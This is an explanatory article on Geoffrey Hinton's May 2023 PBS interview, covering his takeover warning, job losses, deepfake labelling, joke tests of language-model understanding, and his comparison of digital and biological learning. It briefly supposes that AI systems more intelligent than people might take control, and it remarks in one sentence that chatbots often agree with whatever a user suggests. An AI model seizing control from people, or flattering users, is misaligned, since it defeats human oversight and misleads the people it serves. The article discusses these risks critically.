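# Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 interview on Amanpour and Company

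## The interview and what Hinton said in it

On 9 May 2023 the American public-television programme *Amanpour and Company* broadcast an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had worked for about fifty years on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT and similar systems. Hinton had left Google days earlier. He told the interviewer, Hari Sreenivasan, that he had recently come to think digital systems might learn better than brains, and that machines more intelligent than people might take control from them.

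The full transcript is PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), and GBH's page of the same title (2023) lists the running time as 17 minutes 54 seconds. The transcript has errors, such as "collection strengths" where Hinton must have said "connection strengths". The interview was the third in an episode that PBS (2023) lists at just over 55 minutes, after one about Russian propaganda and one about a climate case at the European Court of Human Rights. The host, Christiane Amanpour, introduced Hinton as a man who thinks the threat from AI may be more urgent than climate change. Hinton did not make that comparison in the interview and mentioned climate change only as something AI would help people understand.

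Hinton was 75 at the time of the interview. He had started working on neural networks as a graduate student at Edinburgh in 1972, and in 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularized backpropagation (explained below) as a way of training them. Google bought the company he had founded with two of his students for $44 million in 2013, according to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. By the time he left Google, he was a vice president and engineering fellow. He had also shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He received a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024.

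His departure became public on Monday 1 May, when the *New York Times* ran an interview by Cade Metz. Hinton told the paper that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it, and consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." The same day, he complained on Twitter that Metz had implied he left in order to criticise Google. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces the post, in which Hinton wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and that "Google has acted very responsibly."

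Several interviews followed. By the Tuesday, Hinton had spoken to the BBC and *MIT Technology Review* (Fortune, 2023). Two days after the *Times* article, he told the audience at EmTech Digital, *MIT Technology Review*'s conference, "I'm sounding the alarm" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). On 5 May he appeared on PBS NewsHour (Bennett and Cuevas). The Amanpour broadcast came late in this series, and in it he repeated some of his earlier phrasing, such as the remark, also made at EmTech, that everyone is in the same boat on the existential threat.

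### The terms he used

A neural network is a program made of many simple, linked units. Each link has a number, called its weight or connection strength, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The weights usually start out random, and the network, not a programmer, adjusts them as it works through examples. What it learns is stored in the weights. The design is loosely based on the brain, where, as Hinton told Bennett and Cuevas, "learning consists of changing the strength of those connections."

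Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how to change the weights. The program measures the error between the network's output and the right answer. It then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate for each weight how much the error would grow or shrink if that weight increased slightly. The program then changes each weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If E is the error and w a weight, the new value is w − η × ∂E/∂w, where ∂E/∂w is the effect of the weight on the error and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this an enormous number of times.

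A large language model is a neural network that has learned in this way to predict the next piece of text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the continuation that came next in the training text. A chatbot writes by predicting the next piece, choosing one, adding it to the text and predicting again. Two of these models matter in the interview, Google's PaLM and the one behind ChatGPT.

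Hinton defined "existential threat" for Sreenivasan as the chance that AI systems become more intelligent than people and take control. Many writers use the term to mean human extinction, but in the interview extinction came up only at the end, as one possible result. Hinton did not say that a superintelligence, an AI system much more intelligent than people, existed in 2023.

### A change of mind after fifty years

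Sreenivasan opened by asking whether computer learning had gone the way Hinton expected when he entered the field. Hinton answered that it had, "until very recently". He had planned to build computer models of how the brain learns, mainly to understand the brain, with better machine learning as a side effect. For about fifty years he had assumed that the way to improve the machines was to make them more like brains, but now he suspected that they already had something different and better. Machines that copy the brain would approach human ability from below, and people would have some idea of what they were approaching, but there is no obvious reason for machines that learn by a better method to stop at the human level.

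Asked for a tipping point, Hinton gave three "ingredients". The first was that PaLM could explain why his jokes were funny, his test of whether such systems understood anything. The second was that ChatGPT held, he estimated, thousands of times more knowledge than any one person, with about a hundredth of the brain's connections. The third was that in the previous couple of months he had become convinced that digital systems had a better learning algorithm than the brain, because identical copies of a network can learn from different data and then share what they learned far faster than people can by talking.

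The dating fits his earlier public remarks. Prakash quotes him telling CBS in March 2023, while he was still at Google, that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less.

Sreenivasan then asked about the common description of chatbots as autocomplete. Hinton partly agreed, but argued that a really good autocomplete has to understand what the speaker is saying. He said that older AI research had expected a thinking machine to hold sentence-like expressions and apply logical rules to them, whereas the new models work more like human intuition. He was quite willing to say that the systems think, but he declined to say whether they are sentient, because the people most confident that they aren't cannot say what they mean by the word.

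### Jobs and fake media

The dangers came up when Sreenivasan compared the factory workers who feared robots in the 1980s and 1990s with the office workers who now fear chatbots. Hinton replied that he had mainly been talking about the existential threat. He said job losses and fake media were "also severe", but were different problems that called for different remedies.

Hinton said that machines taking over jobs would raise productivity, which in "a decent society" would leave everyone better off. He feared that instead "it'll make the rich richer and the poor poorer", and he blamed this on how people organise society, not on AI. He has since gone further. Fore reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* that Hinton predicts mass unemployment and warns that technology leaders are "betting on AI replacing a lot of workers."

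That stronger forecast had little support in the labour market by the second half of 2026. In July, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. McCrory works for a company that sells AI, but his finding conflicts with its chief executive's warnings. In November, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* argued that AI may take over many of the tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Neither article does much to weaken what Hinton said in 2023, because the rich can get richer without any change in unemployment if firms produce more with the same staff and their owners keep the gain.

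Hinton proposed treating fake media like counterfeit money. Printing money is a serious crime, he said, and so is passing on a note you know is fake. He thought governments could write very similar rules for fake videos, voices and images, with ten years in prison for anyone who makes a video with AI and doesn't label it as AI-made. Labelled AI videos would still be allowed. He said Senator Bernie Sanders had heard the idea the week before and liked it.

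Sreenivasan pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Governments and banks agree on rules against forgery because their own money is at stake, and he wondered whether they had enough reason to agree on rules against fake videos. Hinton partly agreed. He said that fakes good enough to manipulate voters should alarm any democratic government, but that "some politicians would like to lose democracy." He also thought the problem was already partly out of control, and said it was fairly clear that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had affected the Brexit vote by spreading fake news. He offered no evidence for that, and how much the firm influenced the result, if at all, is disputed. Neither man mentioned that rules against fake videos would also be harder to enforce. A forged banknote is usually spent within reach of police in the country whose currency it imitates, while a fake video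 can come from a country whose government has no interest in prosecuting its maker.

The EU and China now require labels on some AI-generated content, but neither set of rules includes the prison term Hinton proposed. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, those who use AI professionally have had to label deepfakes visibly since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Act does not cover a private person who posts a deepfake on social media. China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025 and translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), do cover private users. They require visible and hidden labels, oblige users to declare AI content when they publish it, and forbid malicious removal of the labels, but refer to other laws for penalties.

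Hinton named fewer risks to Sreenivasan than he did elsewhere that week. He also told Bennett and Cuevas about bias and discrimination, and about polarisation, which he attributed to companies getting people to click on things that make them indignant. Weapons did not come up with Sreenivasan but were prominent in the *MIT Technology Review* interview. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, quotes him from that interview saying that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build robots to kill Ukrainians, and suggesting a treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

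Critics were already complaining that talk of a machine takeover draws attention away from harms like these. When Geoff Bennett raised this objection on NewsHour, Hinton said the other harms were important and people should be working on them too. He wanted to add takeover to the list, not distract from the rest. He also thought governments were most likely to cooperate on takeover, since none of them wants to lose control to a machine. He gave Sreenivasan the same reason, and said it was harder to see where cooperation on the other threats would come from.

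### Google, the pause letter and the close

Sreenivasan next asked what Hinton could say now that he could not have said a few months earlier. "Not much, really," he replied. He explained that anyone who talks to the press while working for a company ought to think about the consequences for the company, because it is paying them. Now that he had given up the money, he could stop thinking about what was good for Google. He complained that everybody wanted to say he had left because Google was doing bad things, which he called "more or less the opposite of the truth." He thought Google had behaved responsibly and that he would be more credible saying so from outside the company.

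Hinton's accounts of his departure from Google are fairly consistent. On NewsHour he said that he had been free to speak there but that "you tend to self-censor", and his CBS interview in March supports the claim that he could speak freely. Brown also reports that he was leaving partly because of his age. The claim that he resigned in protest came from news coverage, and he had been correcting it since the first day.

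In the last part of the interview, Hinton said he thought governments would have to require AI content to be labelled, but that keeping a superintelligence under control would fall mainly to researchers inside the companies, who can run experiments on the systems as they build them. He had not signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, because he thought the request "completely unrealistic" for a technology with so many good uses. His examples included reading medical scans, designing materials for more efficient solar cells and predicting floods. When Sreenivasan asked at the end whether he was optimistic, Hinton said that it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic, and that he could see about five years ahead.

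## The joke test and whether language models understand

Hinton tried his joke test, the first of his three ingredients, on PaLM "a year or two" before the interview and was "slightly shocked" when it passed. The PBS transcript reads "explain my jokes were funny", probably a mishearing of "why jokes were funny", so it is unclear whether the jokes were his own.

Hinton was still using the test in June 2025, when he said on a podcast that "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of research on computers and humour, quotes the remark and connects it to Google's marketing of PaLM, which presented joke explanation as a milestone.

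### What PaLM did

Google announced PaLM in April 2022. It had 540 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) wrote in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that the model could give high-quality explanations of "novel jokes not found on the web". In this demonstration PaLM was completing a document, though Hinton called it a chatbot. The researchers gave it two worked examples, then a new joke with the instruction to explain it, and PaLM continued the text.

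The joke in the announcement involved a whale and the word "pod", which can mean a group of whales or, at Google, a large cluster of AI chips. Infobae (2022) reproduced another joke, about the difference between a zebra and an umbrella. The answer is that one is a striped animal related to horses and the other is a device for keeping off the rain. PaLM's explanation was that this is an anti-joke, in which the listener expects a funny answer and gets an obvious one. This is correct and goes beyond paraphrase, because nothing in the joke describes what the listener expects.

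The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it's great at analyzing them* (2022) quotes the PaLM researchers as saying that they wrote all the jokes themselves, but that the jokes shared "abstract premises" with existing ones, such as wordplay and reversed expectations. The Decoder's *Google PaLM* adds that neither the whale joke nor its explanation was in the training data. PaLM therefore could not have copied the explanation. But its training data could have included many explanations of other puns and anti-jokes, and PaLM could have fitted a familiar kind of explanation to unfamiliar content, much as people do when they explain a pun.

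A few successes like these refute the claim that no language model can explain a new joke. Luck does not plausibly account for them. A program can score well by guessing if it only has to say whether a text is a joke, but Loakman and colleagues consider the chance of producing a coherent explanation by accident vanishingly low. However, the examples don't show how often PaLM failed. Narang and Chowdhery gave no success rate, and companies pick good examples for their announcements. The examples also don't show how PaLM arrived at its explanations, which matters for Hinton's conclusion that it understood the jokes.

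### From autocomplete to understanding

Hinton's wider argument was that a really good autocomplete has to understand the text it is completing. Suppose a model reads the whale joke followed by "This is funny because". If it has learned only which words tend to occur together, it will continue with something vague about whales or humour. To give the right continuation a high probability, it has to connect the two meanings of "pod". Training on enormous amounts of text should therefore favour internal processes that make such connections. Hinton thinks those processes count as understanding.

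The weak point is that memorised phrases and shallow regularities also reduce prediction errors, so training will strengthen them too, wherever they work. Only experiments can show how much of a model's success comes from each source, and the answer may differ from task to task.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more fundamental objection in 2020. They argued that meaning connects words to something outside language, including what the speaker intends, so a system that has seen only text has no way to learn it. They imagined two people on separate islands who talk through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no experience of bears or sticks, so it cannot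 help. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots" for models that string words together by probability without reference to meaning.

The practical part of this objection has weakened, because current chatbots can give usable advice about bears and sticks. People have written so much about both that the text carries a lot of information about how they behave. Many models now learn from images as well. Bender could still answer that the models recombine what people wrote, and that the reader supplies the meaning. The disagreement is then largely about the word "understand". If understanding requires contact with the things words refer to, PaLM did not understand the zebra joke, however well it explained it. PaLM did have some understanding if the word means the ability to draw the right conclusions from what one reads, including in new cases. Hinton's warning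 about takeover depends only on this second sense, because a machine's power over people would depend on what it could work out and do.

### Cats, dogs and intuition

Hinton gave Sreenivasan a puzzle to explain what kind of understanding he meant. It involves choosing between a world in which all cats are female and all dogs are male, and one in which the reverse is true. Both are biological nonsense, but he said the first seems much more natural. He said this is because the brain represents "cat", "man" and "woman" as large patterns of neural activity, and the pattern for "cat" is more like the one for "woman" than the one for "man". The answer is obvious without any reasoning, and he said language models work in the same way.

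A pattern of activity is a list of numbers, one for each unit. A common measure of the similarity of two patterns a and b is s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The measure is 1 when the patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The first world seems more natural if s(cat, woman) + s(dog, man) is larger than s(cat, man) + s(dog, woman).

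This is a plausible account of snap judgments, but the example supports less than Hinton wanted. It explains a stereotype rather than knowledge about cats, and the same mechanism can produce prejudice. Similarity between fixed patterns would not be enough to understand most jokes either. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, but only the second describes something unusual. Language models can tell them apart because they recompute the pattern for each word based on the words around it, which involves much more than comparing fixed patterns.

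Hinton also left out step-by-step reasoning, which was already useful in 2022. Narang and Chowdhery reported that PaLM solved 58% of a set of grade-school maths problems when the examples in its prompt showed the intermediate steps. Reasoning models now routinely write out such steps before they answer. Hinton was right that a network can learn intuitions without being given logical rules, but later systems combine intuition with something closer to the sequential reasoning he contrasted it with.

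### Thinking without sentience

To support his claim that the systems think, Hinton imagined a chatbot that keeps telling him about Beyoncé. He has no interest in her, and eventually realises that the chatbot thinks he is a teenage girl. He insisted that "thinks" has its ordinary meaning here. If he asked the chatbot whether he was a teenage girl, it would say yes, and the earlier conversation would probably show why it had made the mistake.

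Ordinary usage supports Hinton, since people attribute beliefs all the time to explain and predict behaviour. But that usage is loose, and drivers also say that the satnav thinks they are in a field. There is more reason to attribute beliefs to the chatbot than to the satnav, because the chatbot's guess about who the user is can affect its replies on any subject, and it can revise the guess when the user objects. Asking the chatbot what it believes gives only weak evidence, because chatbots often agree with whatever the user suggests. A better test would be to find the activity inside the network that represents the user's age and sex, change it, and see whether the replies change too.

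When Sreenivasan suggested that this sounded close to consciousness, Hinton said that bringing in sentience "just clouds the issue". He was right to set it aside on the question of AI takeover. A chess program can beat every human player whether or not it feels anything, and a system that outwitted people more generally would be just as dangerous if it were unconscious. His complaint that the sceptics can't define sentience is less convincing. People can be sure that a stone is not alive without being able to define life, and "think" and "understand", which he used freely, are hardly easier to define.

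### Joke studies since the interview

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has raised an objection that is easier to test than Bender's. She warns that a model may answer correctly by using shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to correlate with the right answers in a particular test, and then fail when the problem is changed slightly.

In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whether short texts contained a pun. They used an established collection and a new set in which each of 128 puns was paired with a version reworded to remove the pun. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of puns a model found with the share of its finds that were real puns. With the best prompts, GPT-4o's score fell from 93 on the established collection to 87 on the new set, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 91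 to 79. In one example, the researchers replaced "attention", the word that carried the double meaning, with "ukulele", and GPT-4o still explained the sentence as a pun.

A much smaller model trained on the established collection fell from 92.5 to 64. Answering "pun" every time would score about 67 on the new set, so that model had learned almost nothing except the collection's recurring templates. The large models stayed well above that level, so shortcuts explain only part of their success.

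Explaining a joke is harder than spotting one. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, had eight models explain 600 jokes, 150 of each of four types:

- puns on one word with two meanings
- puns on words that sound alike, such as "dyed" and "died"
- popular Reddit jokes that need only common sense
- popular Reddit jokes that depend on news or celebrities

One of the researchers rated all 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and completeness, and counted an explanation as good if it scored at least 4 on both. Two outside raters checked a sample, and their pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with the researcher's about 80% of the time.

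No model was reliable on all four types of joke. GPT-4o did best, puns on a single word were the easiest, and jokes about the news were the hardest. The researchers estimated that the odds of a good explanation were about five and a half times as high for the larger version of a model as for the smaller one. The models left things out more often than they got things wrong. One joke depended on the "Tide Pod Challenge", a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry capsules. The full-size models whose answers the researchers printed all recognised the reference, but GPT-4o Mini missed it and explained the joke as being about teenagers eating messily.

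Loakman and colleagues think the models had probably seen most of the jokes in training but had seldom seen explanations of them. That makes the test easier than one with new jokes, but it still tests more than memory. The models are also old. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the two small reasoning models, which are Llama models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, date from January 2025.

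Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, tested somewhat newer models on HumorBench, a set of about 300 captioned cartoons, most of them from the *New Yorker*'s caption contest or a cartoon library. The models read a description of each cartoon, not the image, and had to explain the joke. For each cartoon, the researchers listed one to three points that a correct explanation must include. In one, a politician tells woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote", and the explanation has to mention both senses of "weasel", the animal and the insult. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, covered 87.5% of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 covered about 80%.

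These figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o graded the answers and was lenient. In a check against human experts, it passed about 15% of the answers that the experts had failed, and failed 6.5% of those they had passed. On the 100 hardest points, no model reached 60%, and o3 came closest. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose the points that models had missed most often. Some misses are still striking. In one cartoon, a shark with a person standing on its back asks another shark for help with "the groceries", and only 40% of the models stated that the groceries are the person. Models may have left out other points because they were obvious. For a cartoon of a man sitting on a giant egg, the required point was that humans don't lay eggs, which a person explaining the joke might not mention either.

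HumorBench is also relevant to Hinton's contrast between intuition and reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, scored 79.8%, against 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size and design that does not. Training on maths and science alone also improved scores, so the models seem to use some general ability to explain jokes, as well as remembered explanations. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse when Narad and colleagues allowed it to reason for longer. In the study by Loakman and colleagues, the small reasoning models did worse than most of the others, perhaps because a weak model that misreads a joke at the start keeps reasoning from that mistake.

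Comparisons between models and people have had mixed results. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) reports that some models explain puns at least as well as people do. In a 2023 experiment on *New Yorker* cartoons, described in *Who's Laughing Now?*, judges preferred human explanations to GPT-4's 68% of the time. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can label a meme correctly from surface patterns without being able to explain it.

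### Right once and right every time

The models in these joke studies are well behind those of late 2026, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. Hinton's method also has a problem, because a model can pass a litmus test by succeeding once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published in November, addresses this problem. It tests 18 models on 544 easy questions, which come in groups of four close variants. The questions cover tasks such as counting mugs in a picture, basic arithmetic and following simple instructions, rather than jokes.

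On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The weakest of the 18 models scored less than 20%.

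Random mistakes alone would cause some of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the results don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The five best models could solve every group when given several attempts, which is better evidence that they use an ability unreliably than that they lack it. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these could not arise with PaLM's jokes, which were plain text.

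## The argument that digital networks learn better than brains

Hinton based his claim that digital networks learn better than brains on two of his three points, the knowledge stored in a chatbot's connections and the sharing of knowledge between identical copies. The other point, that chatbots can understand jokes, does not show that they learn well.

### More knowledge in fewer connections

Hinton told Sreenivasan that systems like ChatGPT have about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion. The PBS transcript then reads "100 as much storage capacity", but he evidently meant a hundredth. He reasoned that because these systems still know thousands of times more than any person, they have "a better way of getting information into the connections." The trillion was an estimate, since OpenAI had not published the size of its newest model, but it was reasonable given PaLM's 540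 billion weights.

By his figures, even if "thousands" means only 1,000, the model holds 1,000 times as much knowledge as a person in one hundredth as many connections. Each of its connections would therefore account for 100,000 times as much knowledge as one of the brain's.

The figure of a thousand is the least reliable, because nobody has measured what a person knows in units that also fit a chatbot. Hinton spoke of "basic common-sense knowledge", but chatbots outdo people most on the kind of facts that people look up. His count leaves out how to tie a shoelace, what a friend's voice sounds like and where the cups are in the kitchen at home. On a panel with Hinton in October 2023, Pietro Perona, a computer-vision researcher at Caltech, made the related argument that at least part of what people know how to do has to come from having a body (transcript from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds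 and Machines, CBMM 2023).

The brain also has to see, move and keep the body running. Vision alone occupies roughly a quarter of the human cerebral cortex. But these tasks cannot explain the whole difference. Even if only 1% of the brain's connections held general knowledge, the model's advantage per connection would still be 1,000-fold, down from 100,000-fold.

### What a weight and a synapse can hold

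A weight can store no more information than a synapse, the junction between two brain cells. Both seem to hold a few bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model's weights can store by training small language models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. The researchers added strings until the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. The largest model had 6.9 million weights, so applying the result to a trillion weights is a long extrapolation. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested factual knowledge and found that models stored about 2 bits per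 weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

Nobody can directly read what a synapse stores, so Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured synapses' size, which closely tracks their strength. In tissue from the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, they found 17 pairs of synapses in which the same nerve fibre met the same branch of another cell twice. Both synapses in a pair had been through the same activity, so any difference in size showed how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse. The typical variation was only about 8%. With that variation, the 60-fold range of sizes across the sample allowed about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits (log₂ 26) per synapse.

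Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the main sample with a different method and found 24 synapse sizes, or 4.1 to 4.59 bits per synapse. Other synapses may hold less, since *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only five sizes, or about 2 bits, in another part of the hippocampus.

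At 3.6 bits each, a trillion weights can hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses can hold 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes. That makes the brain's capacity about 130 times the model's, close to Hinton's factor of 100. The comparison probably overstates the brain's advantage, because Morris and colleagues measured what a working model had retained, while Bartol and colleagues counted the synapse sizes that an observer could tell apart. As *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out, counting states gives an upper bound, not the amount that a network of synapses can store and safely retrieve.

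By these totals, if the model is filled to capacity and knows 1,000 times more than a person, the person knows 3.6 billion bits, less than a thousandth of one percent of the brain's estimated capacity. The brain would then either leave almost all of its capacity unused or use most of it to store things Hinton did not count.

Another, simpler reason that a person knows fewer facts than a chatbot is that the person has read much less. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can learn a language from under 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Adults have taken in more words than children, but far fewer than the trillions in a model's training data. If a model knows thousands of times more than a person after reading thousands of times more, it has not learned more from each word.

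Brains have little experience relative to their number of connections, while models have few weights relative to their training data. Someone aged 60 has lived for about 1.9 billion seconds, so the brain has more than 50,000 connections for each second of experience and little need to use them sparingly. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly 1,900 for each weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes of its 7 terabytes of training text, so it has to keep the patterns that recur and discard most of the rest. In Morris and colleagues' experiments with real text, models memorised until they reached capacity and only then started to learn general patterns.

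Hinton was right that language models store a great deal of knowledge in few connections. That is evidence of a better learning method only if the brain has the same task, and a brain takes in much less text than a model does.

### Copies that share what they learn

Hinton's argument about sharing depends less on guesses about the brain. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies of a network. One copy reads a page of chemistry, and backpropagation computes a change of +0.04 for that weight. The other reads a page of law and gets a change of −0.02. The average change is (0.04 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. After they do the same with every other weight, the copies are identical again, and each has learned from both pages after reading only one.

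Hinton told Sreenivasan that the copies communicate "just by copying the weight", which is imprecise, because a copy that simply took over another's weights would lose what it had just learned. Averaging the weights avoids this. The error on all the pages together is the average of the errors on the separate pages, so the best small change for all of them is the average of the separate changes. If the copies start identical and average their changes after every step, the result is exactly what one copy would have got by studying all the pages before changing its weights. If they train separately for longer, averaging only approximates that result.

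Developers train large models this way, running many copies in parallel. In Hinton's example, 10,000 copies can process 10,000 times as much text as one copy in the same time. One copy could in principle process the same text, but it would take 10,000 times as long. Nobody would wait that long, so in practice speed determines how much the model learns.

People cannot pool their learning like this because no connection in one brain has an exact counterpart in another. Averaging the strengths of two people's synapses would therefore not combine what they had learned. People can only learn from each other's behaviour, including what they say and write.

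Machine learning has a similar technique, distillation, which Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in a 2015 paper. A learner network trains to reproduce a teacher network's outputs, so the two can have different designs. The learner benefits from seeing all the teacher's probabilities and not just its final answer. Given a picture of a BMW, an image-recognition network may assign a very high probability to "BMW", a tiny one to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The learner can pick up from these numbers that cars look more like trucks than like vegetables. A human teacher's sentences carry much less of this detail. Brown reports that Hinton's example at EmTech was teaching someone quantum mechanics, which he called "a long, painful process".

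### The idea's origin in analog hardware

On 25 May 2023, sixteen days after the broadcast, Hinton gave a public lecture in Cambridge about how he had arrived at this argument while looking for a way to make computers use less energy. He explains in the abstract (Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, 2023) that digital computers need a lot of power and precise manufacturing so that different machines can run exactly the same computation. A computer that learns could instead use cheap, low-power analog circuits, which compute with continuous physical quantities such as voltages, and learn to exploit the quirks of its own components.

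The drawback of analog hardware is what Hinton calls mortal computation. Manufacturing leaves small differences between analog chips, so a network that has learned to work with one chip's quirks will not run properly on another. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes such a network as "intrinsically tied" to its hardware. When the hardware fails, the knowledge is lost unless a newer machine has already learned to imitate the old one's outputs. A digital network survives as long as someone has a record of its weights and a machine to run them on.

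Brains are mortal in this sense. At the CBMM panel in October, Hinton recalled having "an epiphany" that spring while thinking about analog computation. He had realised that the digital approach might be the better form of intelligence, though it "couldn't evolve because it's so energy-intensive."

The Cambridge abstract also separates two claims that Hinton combined in the interview with Sreenivasan. The first is that digital copies can share what they learn. The second is that digital computers can use backpropagation, which "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware." In the interview, he cited fast sharing as a reason for calling the digital algorithm better. But that advantage comes from running identical copies, whichever algorithm they use, and a network that learned by a poor method could still average its weight changes across 10,000 machines.

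The claim about backpropagation has decent support, but the evidence compares backpropagation with methods that engineers have tried, not with whatever the brain does. Hinton himself proposed one alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, which has no backward pass through the layers. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) says the algorithm avoids two obstacles to efficient custom hardware but is less effective than backpropagation. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* similarly finds that many brain-inspired methods suit analog hardware but are not necessarily competitive on digital machines.

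Separating the claims also weakens the storage comparison. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, an abstract for a later talk, Hinton says sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He told Sreenivasan nearly the same thing. If sharing explains why chatbots know so much, how much they know is not independent evidence that backpropagation is better than the brain's method.

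### Trillions of bits against hundreds

Hinton said that copies of a model can exchange trillions of bits a second, while people using sentences exchange hundreds. At 100 bits a second, sending a trillion bits would take about 317 years.

Hinton was generous about how quickly human speech conveys information. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* describes a 2019 study in which Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages. They multiplied the number of syllables spoken per second by the information in each syllable, measured by how hard it is to predict the next one. The languages ranged from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, but speakers of the denser ones talked more slowly, so all conveyed about 39 bits a second. Conveying a trillion bits at that rate would take about 810 years. The measure ignores tone of voice and gesture, but including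 them would still leave speech far slower than digital networks.

The figure for the machines reasonably describes how much data they exchange. At 16 bits per weight, a full set of changes to a trillion weights takes 16 trillion bits. But the figure greatly overstates how much the copies learn from one another. Suppose a copy has just read a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Identifying one token takes at most about 17 bits, so the copy has received no more than 17 million bits of new information, and its weight changes cannot contain more new information than that.

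Speaking 17 million bits at 39 bits a second would take about five days without a break. This is a fairer comparison than 810 years, but people still do far worse than digital networks. The listener would forget most of what was said, and 10,000 copies of a network can each contribute a different million tokens at the same time.

### How much data learning takes

The usual objection to Hinton's claim is that children need far less data than language models. Warstadt and colleagues add that the models still do worse than people on many tests, despite reading thousands of times more text. Models also seem to need a lot of repetition to learn facts. Those in *Physics of Language Models* saw each fact 1,000 times to reach their full capacity, whereas a person can remember a piece of gossip after hearing it once.

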